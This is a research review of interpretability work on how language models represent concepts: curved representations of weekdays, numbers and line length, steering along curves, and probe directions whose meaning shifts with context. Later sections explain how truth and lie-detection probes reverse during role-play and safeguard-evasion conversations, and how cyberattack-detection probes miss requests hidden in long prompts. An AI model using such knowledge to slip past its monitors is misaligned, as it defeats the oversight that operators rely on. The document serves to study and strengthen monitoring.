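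Gupta and colleagues also took web page excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven points by the same vector. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. This is good evidence for the addition claim, since the day and its context made largely separate contributions. However, there are only seven weekdays, whereas a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might fill its curve.

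### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a fixed matrix times the list

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while each pair goes round a circle, so the whole is a kind of helix. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 all have the same angle, which therefore gives the last digit.

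The model can add by combining angles. On that circle, 3 is at 108 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 after a full turn. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. The other parts of the helix supply the tens. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, they found that attention moves the helices for both numbers to the last token, a few feed-forward layers build the helix for the sum, and later layers use it to output the answer.

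To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, replaced the activation for that number with the helix's version of the original, and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. These are the results at the best layer for four of their tasks:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Top 9 principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
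| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix also has nine terms, so the comparison with principal components is fair. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The principal components did better for multiplication and division, so the activations probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

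The helix also explains how at least one model calculates with months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as numbers instead of rotating around a circle of 12. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 features as for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from questions about months into unrelated sums, the model gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. A set of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

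These results are compatible with the earlier interventions on circles, which changed the day the model started counting from but did not show how it counted. They also show that a suggestive shape in a model's representations is weak evidence of how the model computes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle for the answer became reliably detectable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had done the addition.

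### Why a concept might bend

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a general theory of such shapes. A representation is still a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, but each direction can now vary within a subspace that belongs to its feature. The direction is a unit vector, and its position in the subspace gives the feature's value, such as a particular colour or year.

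The proposed explanation for the bending is based on later layers computing weighted sums of what the model stores. Suppose a value *z* runs from 0 to 1. If the model stores only *z*, every weighted sum either rises or falls steadily with *z*. If it also stores *z*², a later layer can compute *z* − *z*², which peaks at *z* = 0.5, and so detect values near the middle in one step. Each further power of *z* allows more such readouts but bends the curve into another dimension. On this account, curves arise because they let later layers read more information linearly, the same advantage that *Toy Models of Superposition* used to argue for fixed directions.

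The theory also gives a meaning to distance along the curve. Suppose that for nearby values, a distance *d* apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is *g*(*d*²), where *g* falls as *d* grows. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart. Since *g*(0) = 1, the distance between the vectors for two very close values is about

√(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*.

Adding up many such small steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept, but the straight-line distance between far-apart points is not necessarily proportional to it.

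In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distance along the curve matched a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. They tried this scale only after finding that distance was not proportional to the number of years, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

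### How Claude counts characters

The most detailed example from a production model is how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model continuing such a text has to predict where each line ends. Because it receives only tokens, it must work out how many characters the current line has, how many a line can hold and whether the next word is too long. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using prose that they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

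A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters in the line so far with an R² of 0.985. However, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show that the count lies along a single direction.

Ten latents from a dictionary follow this curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and neighboring ranges overlap, so two or three latents are usually active at a time. Together they reconstruct the curve well, apart from slight kinks. The ten latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation. The dictionary helped the researchers find it without knowing what to look for, and the curve made the later steps easier to understand.

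One experiment tested whether the model uses the curve, with a prompt in which the word "aluminum" was too long to fit on the rest of the line. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model started a new line. Removing those dimensions made its predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but not elsewhere.

A single direction could store the count, but it would be hard to use. An attention head compares two vectors by applying linear maps and taking a dot product. If the count *i* and the line width *k* were single numbers, the result would be a multiple of *i* × *k*, which keeps growing with *i* and gives no signal when the line is nearly full. If they are angles on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount, and the dot product

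cos(θᵢ − θₖ + offset)

is largest when a particular number of characters remain. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that work on this principle. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.

Representing counts along one direction would also make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and the rescaling step before each layer would remove most of the differences in length. A curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths and separates them by angle.

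To decide whether to break the line, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5. So the model uses curved representations to produce a linearly separable result.

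It is less clear how far this extends to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone does not determine how well open models predict line breaks. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the dimensions of a similar helix from layer 5 had little effect on counts in the normal range of 20 to 150 characters, but errors grew as lines got wider. A visible curve may therefore be only one of several ways a model counts characters.

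### Steering along the curve

Steering in a straight line between two points on a curve moves the activation through regions that the model's own activations may never reach. Three studies in 2026 tested whether steering along the curve works better.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve. The researchers then added part of the difference-of-means vector to activations for a mean of 300, to move them towards 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was much too large. Steering along the curve kept it much closer to 100.

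The wide spread may be less unnatural than it seems. The model's predictions also spread out when the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight-line steering might put the model in a similar state of uncertainty, though the study did not test this.

Linear probes could still identify the means. One probe per layer, with a separate direction for each of nine means, did so with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a direction that separated a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only for nearby means, so the direction for "higher mean" changed along the curve.

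*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied steering along curves to traits such as power-seeking, whose values have no known natural order, in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The method maps activations into a space that includes products of their entries, steers in a straight line there and maps the result back, which produces a curved path. It consistently beat straight-line steering on several traits. In tests on artificial data on the surface of a sphere, with the curvature varied, the advantage was clear only when the curvature was high.

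Their evidence that the real activations are curved is less convincing. They trained autoencoders on the activations, measured the shortest path between pairs of points under a learned notion of distance, and divided it by the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's internal coordinates. Ratios above 1 were common. But those coordinates have no natural scale, so an autoencoder that doubled all distances would give a ratio of 2 for a flat space. The steering results are better evidence, although a more flexible method could also perform better for reasons other than curvature.

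The third study, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared activations with outputs in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", the model gives most of the probability to the right answer and some to its neighbours, so its output probabilities also form a curve. The researchers checked how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve:

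| Concept | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering from one day to another along the activation curve moved the probability through the days in between. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and halfway along, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day. Searching for activations that would produce natural-looking outputs also gave a path that followed the activation curve.

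However, they steered at layer 28 of 32, where activations translate almost directly into word probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 with the same prompts, the output changed in steps, moving little near each day and rapidly between days. The smooth transitions may therefore reflect the output more than the model's representation of weekdays in its earlier layers.

Both paths also start and end at the same points, so someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday can use the straight vector at full strength. The curve matters when steering at intermediate strengths or reusing the vector from a different starting day.

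### Curves inside flat subspaces

Defenders of linear representation can accept all of these curves. A circle lies in a plane, and six dimensions out of thousands contain nearly all of Claude's counting curve. The activation can still be a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature's subspace. A linear probe can also still work. In the weekday table, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday perfectly. Engels and colleagues likewise consider their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a small flat subspace, and call them nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

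Rotation is a linear map, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. A model can therefore do many computations on curved representations with ordinary linear algebra.

But accepting this reply means dropping the claim that each concept has one dimension, which makes the hypothesis less useful. No single vector can be added to every weekday to move it one day later, and halving a steering vector may not halve its effect. To steer properly, a researcher has to know the concept's shape, which is feasible to find for weekdays but much harder for deception.

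Saying that a curve lies in some flat subspace also rules out nothing unless the number of dimensions is limited, because any 150 points fit in a flat subspace of 149 dimensions. The findings that six dimensions are nearly enough for 150 counts, and that context shifts all seven weekdays by roughly the same vector, are informative because they could have turned out otherwise. These results support a version of the hypothesis in which features add together but each may need several dimensions.

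### Position stored as length

A small recurrent network provides a stronger counterexample. Recurrent networks read tokens one at a time and update a single vector, the state, at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored each token along the same direction wherever it occurred, and encoded its position in the length of the vector along that direction.

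For example, let token A be (1, 0) and token B be (0, 1), and multiply them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the first, second and third positions. The sequence ABA becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The larger entry shows that the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) then leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is A. The researchers call these "onion" representations because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

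No linear probe can read the second token. The two entries always add up to 1.11, so all eight possible sequences lie on one straight line. In order of increasing first entry, the second token is B for two sequences, A for two, B for two and A for two. A linear probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it can cut the line only once. The addition claim holds in a narrow sense, because the vectors do add. But the scaling claim fails, because a vector ten times as long means a different position, not more of the same thing.

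The researchers tested three accounts of how the networks store sequences by trying to change one or more tokens in the stored state. The columns show how often each method produced the intended sequence:

| Entries in the state | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | One direction per token, scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
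| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the last method worked in the two smallest networks, while the largest had a separate subspace for each position, as the linear hypothesis predicts. The scaled directions also worked in the large networks, but probably because they can approximate how those networks store tokens, so this result isn't evidence of an onion. The smallest networks may not have enough space for a linear code. With 30 possible tokens in nine positions, a linear code needs 270 distinguishable directions, while an onion needs only 30.

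Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise there, since large language models also have to fit very many features into relatively few dimensions. One reason to doubt this is that a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it does not have to fit a whole sequence into one vector. Another is that vectors are rescaled before each layer, which makes their length a poor way to store fine distinctions. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason Claude uses a curve.

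In the examples from large transformers, the angle identifies the value, and length seems to indicate strength or confidence. The closest example to an onion representation, in which vectors of different lengths mean different things, is Hewitt's trained steering vector. It made the model perform a different task at each of four strengths, but models may never produce such a vector on their own.

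Researchers could easily have missed such codes because their standard tools are all designed to find directions. In the GRU with 64 entries, even an ordinary nonlinear probe could not recover the sequence. Only probes that removed one token at a time succeeded, and a researcher would have to suspect an onion-like code before building one.

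## Directions whose meaning changes with context

A model could represent truth linearly within every conversation, but along a different direction in each. People who use probes and steering vectors on new text therefore assume linearity and also that a direction found on one set of texts keeps its meaning on others.

Early work gave reason to doubt that a direction keeps the same meaning in every context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) fitted truth probes to Llama 2 and OLMo models, then put other sentences before the statements. The probe readings changed with relevant premises, as they should, but often also with irrelevant sentences.

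### Replaying a conversation

The Google DeepMind study *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The researchers prepared yes/no questions on general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and on the topic of each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They added each question to the end of a conversation, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and saved the activation on the answer token so that they could compare both answers regardless of which one the model would have given.

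They fitted a logistic regression to the general questions to find a direction for factuality. If φ(*q*, *a*) is its reading for answer *a* to question *q*, their summary measure is

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, factual answer) − φ(*q*, other answer)],

added up over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe now tends to rate the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

The researchers' first direction was easy to reverse. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers as examples, the margin on general questions became negative. A direction for ethics also reversed. The probe might have tracked whichever answer the model was likely to give, so they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training examples. The probe then had to find a direction that worked with and without the prompt.

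The new direction still reversed during longer conversations. The researchers replayed two that Gemma had not written. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness, and the other was a role-play in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions on the topic but roughly unchanged for general facts. The model's own answers showed a similar pattern. This is how often they were factually correct:

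| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| the model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The choice of layer made little difference once factuality became reliably readable, around layers 24 to 26, because the reversal was present from there on. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could.

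### When the effect weakened

Stories changed the readings much less than conversations did. The readings barely changed after the model told a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and shifted somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name became conscious.

Smaller models also changed less. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little, perhaps because it is worse at following a long context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a preceding conversation, so the researchers had no reliable baseline for the longer tests.

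The shifts could reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin on chakras questions recovered substantially but did not rise above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts fell, although the model still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

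The effect of steering could also reverse. For this test, the researchers fitted a direction on the token before the answer. Steering along it there normally made the model more likely to say "yes", but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. It kept its usual effect in the consciousness conversation, so a vector that passes a test in one long conversation may still fail in another. One response is to make the intervention depend on the context. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) does this by training small changes to the model's attention.

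The study covers only a few conversations, which the researchers picked partly because they were dramatic. The main readings also come from a token after the model has its answer, so they cannot show that the model used the factuality direction to choose that answer.

### Did truth move, or did the probe track something else?

Karlekar and colleagues give two explanations for directions that fail in a new context, and either could apply here. The model may have begun to represent truth along a different direction during the conversation, or the probe may have been tracking something else all along that usually accompanies truth, such as what the current speaker would assert.

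Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 1 if the current speaker accepts the statement and −1 if not. An ordinary assistant accepts true statements, giving (1, 1), and rejects false ones, giving (−1, −1), so a probe that reads only the second entry seems to detect truth perfectly. When the model plays a believer in chakras, a true statement that the character rejects gives (1, −1). The probe then outputs −1, although the direction for truth has not changed.

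If the direction representing truth had changed, the model might instead represent true statements as (1, 0) early in the conversation and as (−0.6, 0.8) later. The output of the old probe, which reads the first entry, would fall from 1 to −0.6. A new probe along (−0.6, 0.8) would output 1 for the later statements.

The opposite-day examples in the training data rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, because a direction for "what the speaker will say" would have failed on them. But a direction for "what the speaker believes" could pass that test, since someone playing opposite day doesn't believe the false things they say, and it could still reverse when the model plays a believer in chakras. This would also explain why general facts were unaffected, since such a believer has no reason to think that sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues likewise favour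 role-play over a deeper change in the model's beliefs, but their results don't exclude a change of direction limited to the topic of the conversation.

A better test would use true and false statements late in a conversation, including some of each that the character accepts and some that it rejects. Researchers would train a new truth probe on some topics and test it on others. If the probe worked on the other topics and also at the start of the conversation, a stable truth direction would have existed and the original probe would have missed it. If it worked only late in the conversation, the direction representing truth would have changed. If no linear probe worked late in the conversation, truth would no longer be linearly readable at that point.

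### True answers from false characters

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this test, but only with single questions and answers. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same character prompt, so a probe could no longer succeed by detecting which prompt preceded the answer.

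They also built tests in which truth went against something that usually accompanies it. In one, the character privately held a false belief. In another, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing scores 0.5 and a score below that means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones:

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Character's belief is false | Only the wrong answer follows instructions |
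|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

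The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training included extra questions to which the obedient answer is false, so that it could separate truth from obedience. Its success supports the second explanation for the older probes' failures. Truth was still readable along a direction while the model played a character, but several probes had learned to detect obedience or something close to it.

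It is less clear whether this also explains the reversals in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also used Gemma 3 27B, one of the three models, and their opposite-day examples resemble the questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, yet their direction still reversed. They used long conversations instead of one-line character prompts and read a different token. Von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to future work. They also suspect that other confusions remain, because the "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4 passed all their tests of likely confusions but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

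*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) separated truth from a character's beliefs by comparing false claims that a historical figure would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that distinguished the two kinds of claim was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Asking the model to play the figure changed what it said but had little effect on the truth readings. These results also suggest that a model can represent truth and a character's beliefs separately. The researchers mostly put the claims in the user's message but report similar results with the claims in the model's own reply.

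A frozen probe may also track different things in different models. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model settled on. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

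### Longer texts and further training

In a preliminary note from September 2025, Anthropic researchers found that context also affects which dictionary latents are active. They measured the overlap between English and French versions of the same paragraph as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in at least one. The overlap tended to be higher for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first. For unrelated sentences it tended to be lower at the end, so the increase was probably not just due to position in the text.

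The researchers think the model builds a richer understanding as it reads. This could happen without any latent changing its meaning, if the same latents became active more consistently. Even so, it suggests that isolated sentences may be a poor guide to which latents a model uses in longer texts.

Further training can also change a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of the model further trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It used 200 mathematics problems to represent reasoning and 200 trivia questions to represent recall. In each model, a single direction separated the two groups perfectly or almost perfectly, but the directions before and after GRPO had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across layers, falling to 0.17 in the middle layers.

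Two ways of estimating the direction in the original model agreed much better, with an average cosine of 0.85, so the change is probably more than estimation error. The old direction might still be enough to tell the two groups apart, because with a cosine of 0.45 it would pick up 45% of the distance between their averages. The direction may also have had little to do with reasoning, since a classifier that used only word frequencies was 96% accurate.

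How much fine-tuning changes a truth direction depends on the kind of training. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted truth probes after several kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B. Training on 300 answers in a character's voice left the direction fairly close to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. The similarity fell to 0.40 after more extensive character training and to about 0.58 after training that produced emergent misalignment. A team that retrains a model therefore has reason to retest its probes, even if the concept is still easy to read.

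### Finding a direction that several contexts share

Karlekar and colleagues propose a method for finding more reliable directions, called Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). It needs training examples from several labelled contexts, such as harmful requests made directly and harmful requests hidden in a role-play. For an activation *h* from context *c*, it computes

score = *w*₀·*h* + *w*_c·*h* + *b*,

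where *w*₀ is a direction shared by all contexts and *w*_c is a perpendicular direction for that context alone. Training fits both together, sometimes with a penalty if the shared direction works much better in some contexts than in others. Users can then apply the whole formula or, if they don't know the context, only the shared part.

In the main test on harmful requests, 95% of the harmful training examples used role-play or other disguises, while 95% of the harmless ones were direct. A probe could do well by detecting disguises. The researchers then weakened or reversed this link in the test data. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2B:

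| Test data | Logistic regression | CARE, shared direction | CARE, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| same link as in training | 94.5% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| no link | 70.8% | 86.8% | 70.4% |
| reversed link | 46.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |

The shared direction was slightly less accurate on familiar data but far more accurate when the link between disguise and harm changed. Adding the context-specific direction did not help in that case, probably because it had learned that disguised requests were usually harmful. On a new set of prompts, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best other method.

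The results for Qwen2.5-7B were weaker. With the link reversed, the shared direction's accuracy was only 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another, compared with about 50% for guessing. That was still better than logistic regression, but not good enough for a monitor.

Researchers can also use CARE to test whether a model encodes a concept differently in different contexts. They swap the context-specific directions, for instance by using the role-play direction on direct requests, and measure how much accuracy falls. In artificial data with a known structure, swapping barely reduced accuracy when the shared direction represented the whole concept, but reduced it a lot when each context had its own direction. The same test could compare early and late turns of a conversation as two contexts, but the experiments used only short, separate texts.

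### Monitoring a long conversation

A monitor can fail on long inputs even if its direction keeps its meaning. Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A linear probe that averaged its readings over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging explains most of this gap. If the probe reads 10 on each of 500 harmful tokens and 0 on the rest of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is only 0.006.

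When the probe used the same direction but took the highest running average instead, the share of long attacks it missed fell to 1.7%, so the direction still worked. But this version also raised false alarms on 14% of ordinary long coding prompts, up from 0.5%, and on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. More elaborate probes balanced the two kinds of error better, and the findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini.

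A probe that detects missing information in single questions can fail in conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to detect single questions with too little information to answer, then applied them unchanged to conversations in which the user supplied the details one message at a time. At the middle and late layers, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models, where guessing scores 0.5. In 74–98% of conversations, they indicated that the model had enough information before it did, on average one to two turns too early.

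New probes fitted to the conversations scored about 0.93, and their directions were 57 to 81 degrees away from the space spanned by the single-question directions. A classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did just as well, so the new probes may have detected little more than how much the user had said. The large angles therefore may not mean that the model represents the concept in a different direction during conversations.

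The result from Lampinen and colleagues is the most worrying for truth monitoring, because the probe's readings on general facts stayed normal while those on the conversation's topic reversed. An operator who checked the probe halfway through the conversation with a few science questions would have found nothing wrong. A useful check would need true and false statements about the topic itself, placed late in the conversation. The conversations that caused the reversals involved role-play or attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so it is not known how often a monitor would face this problem in ordinary use.
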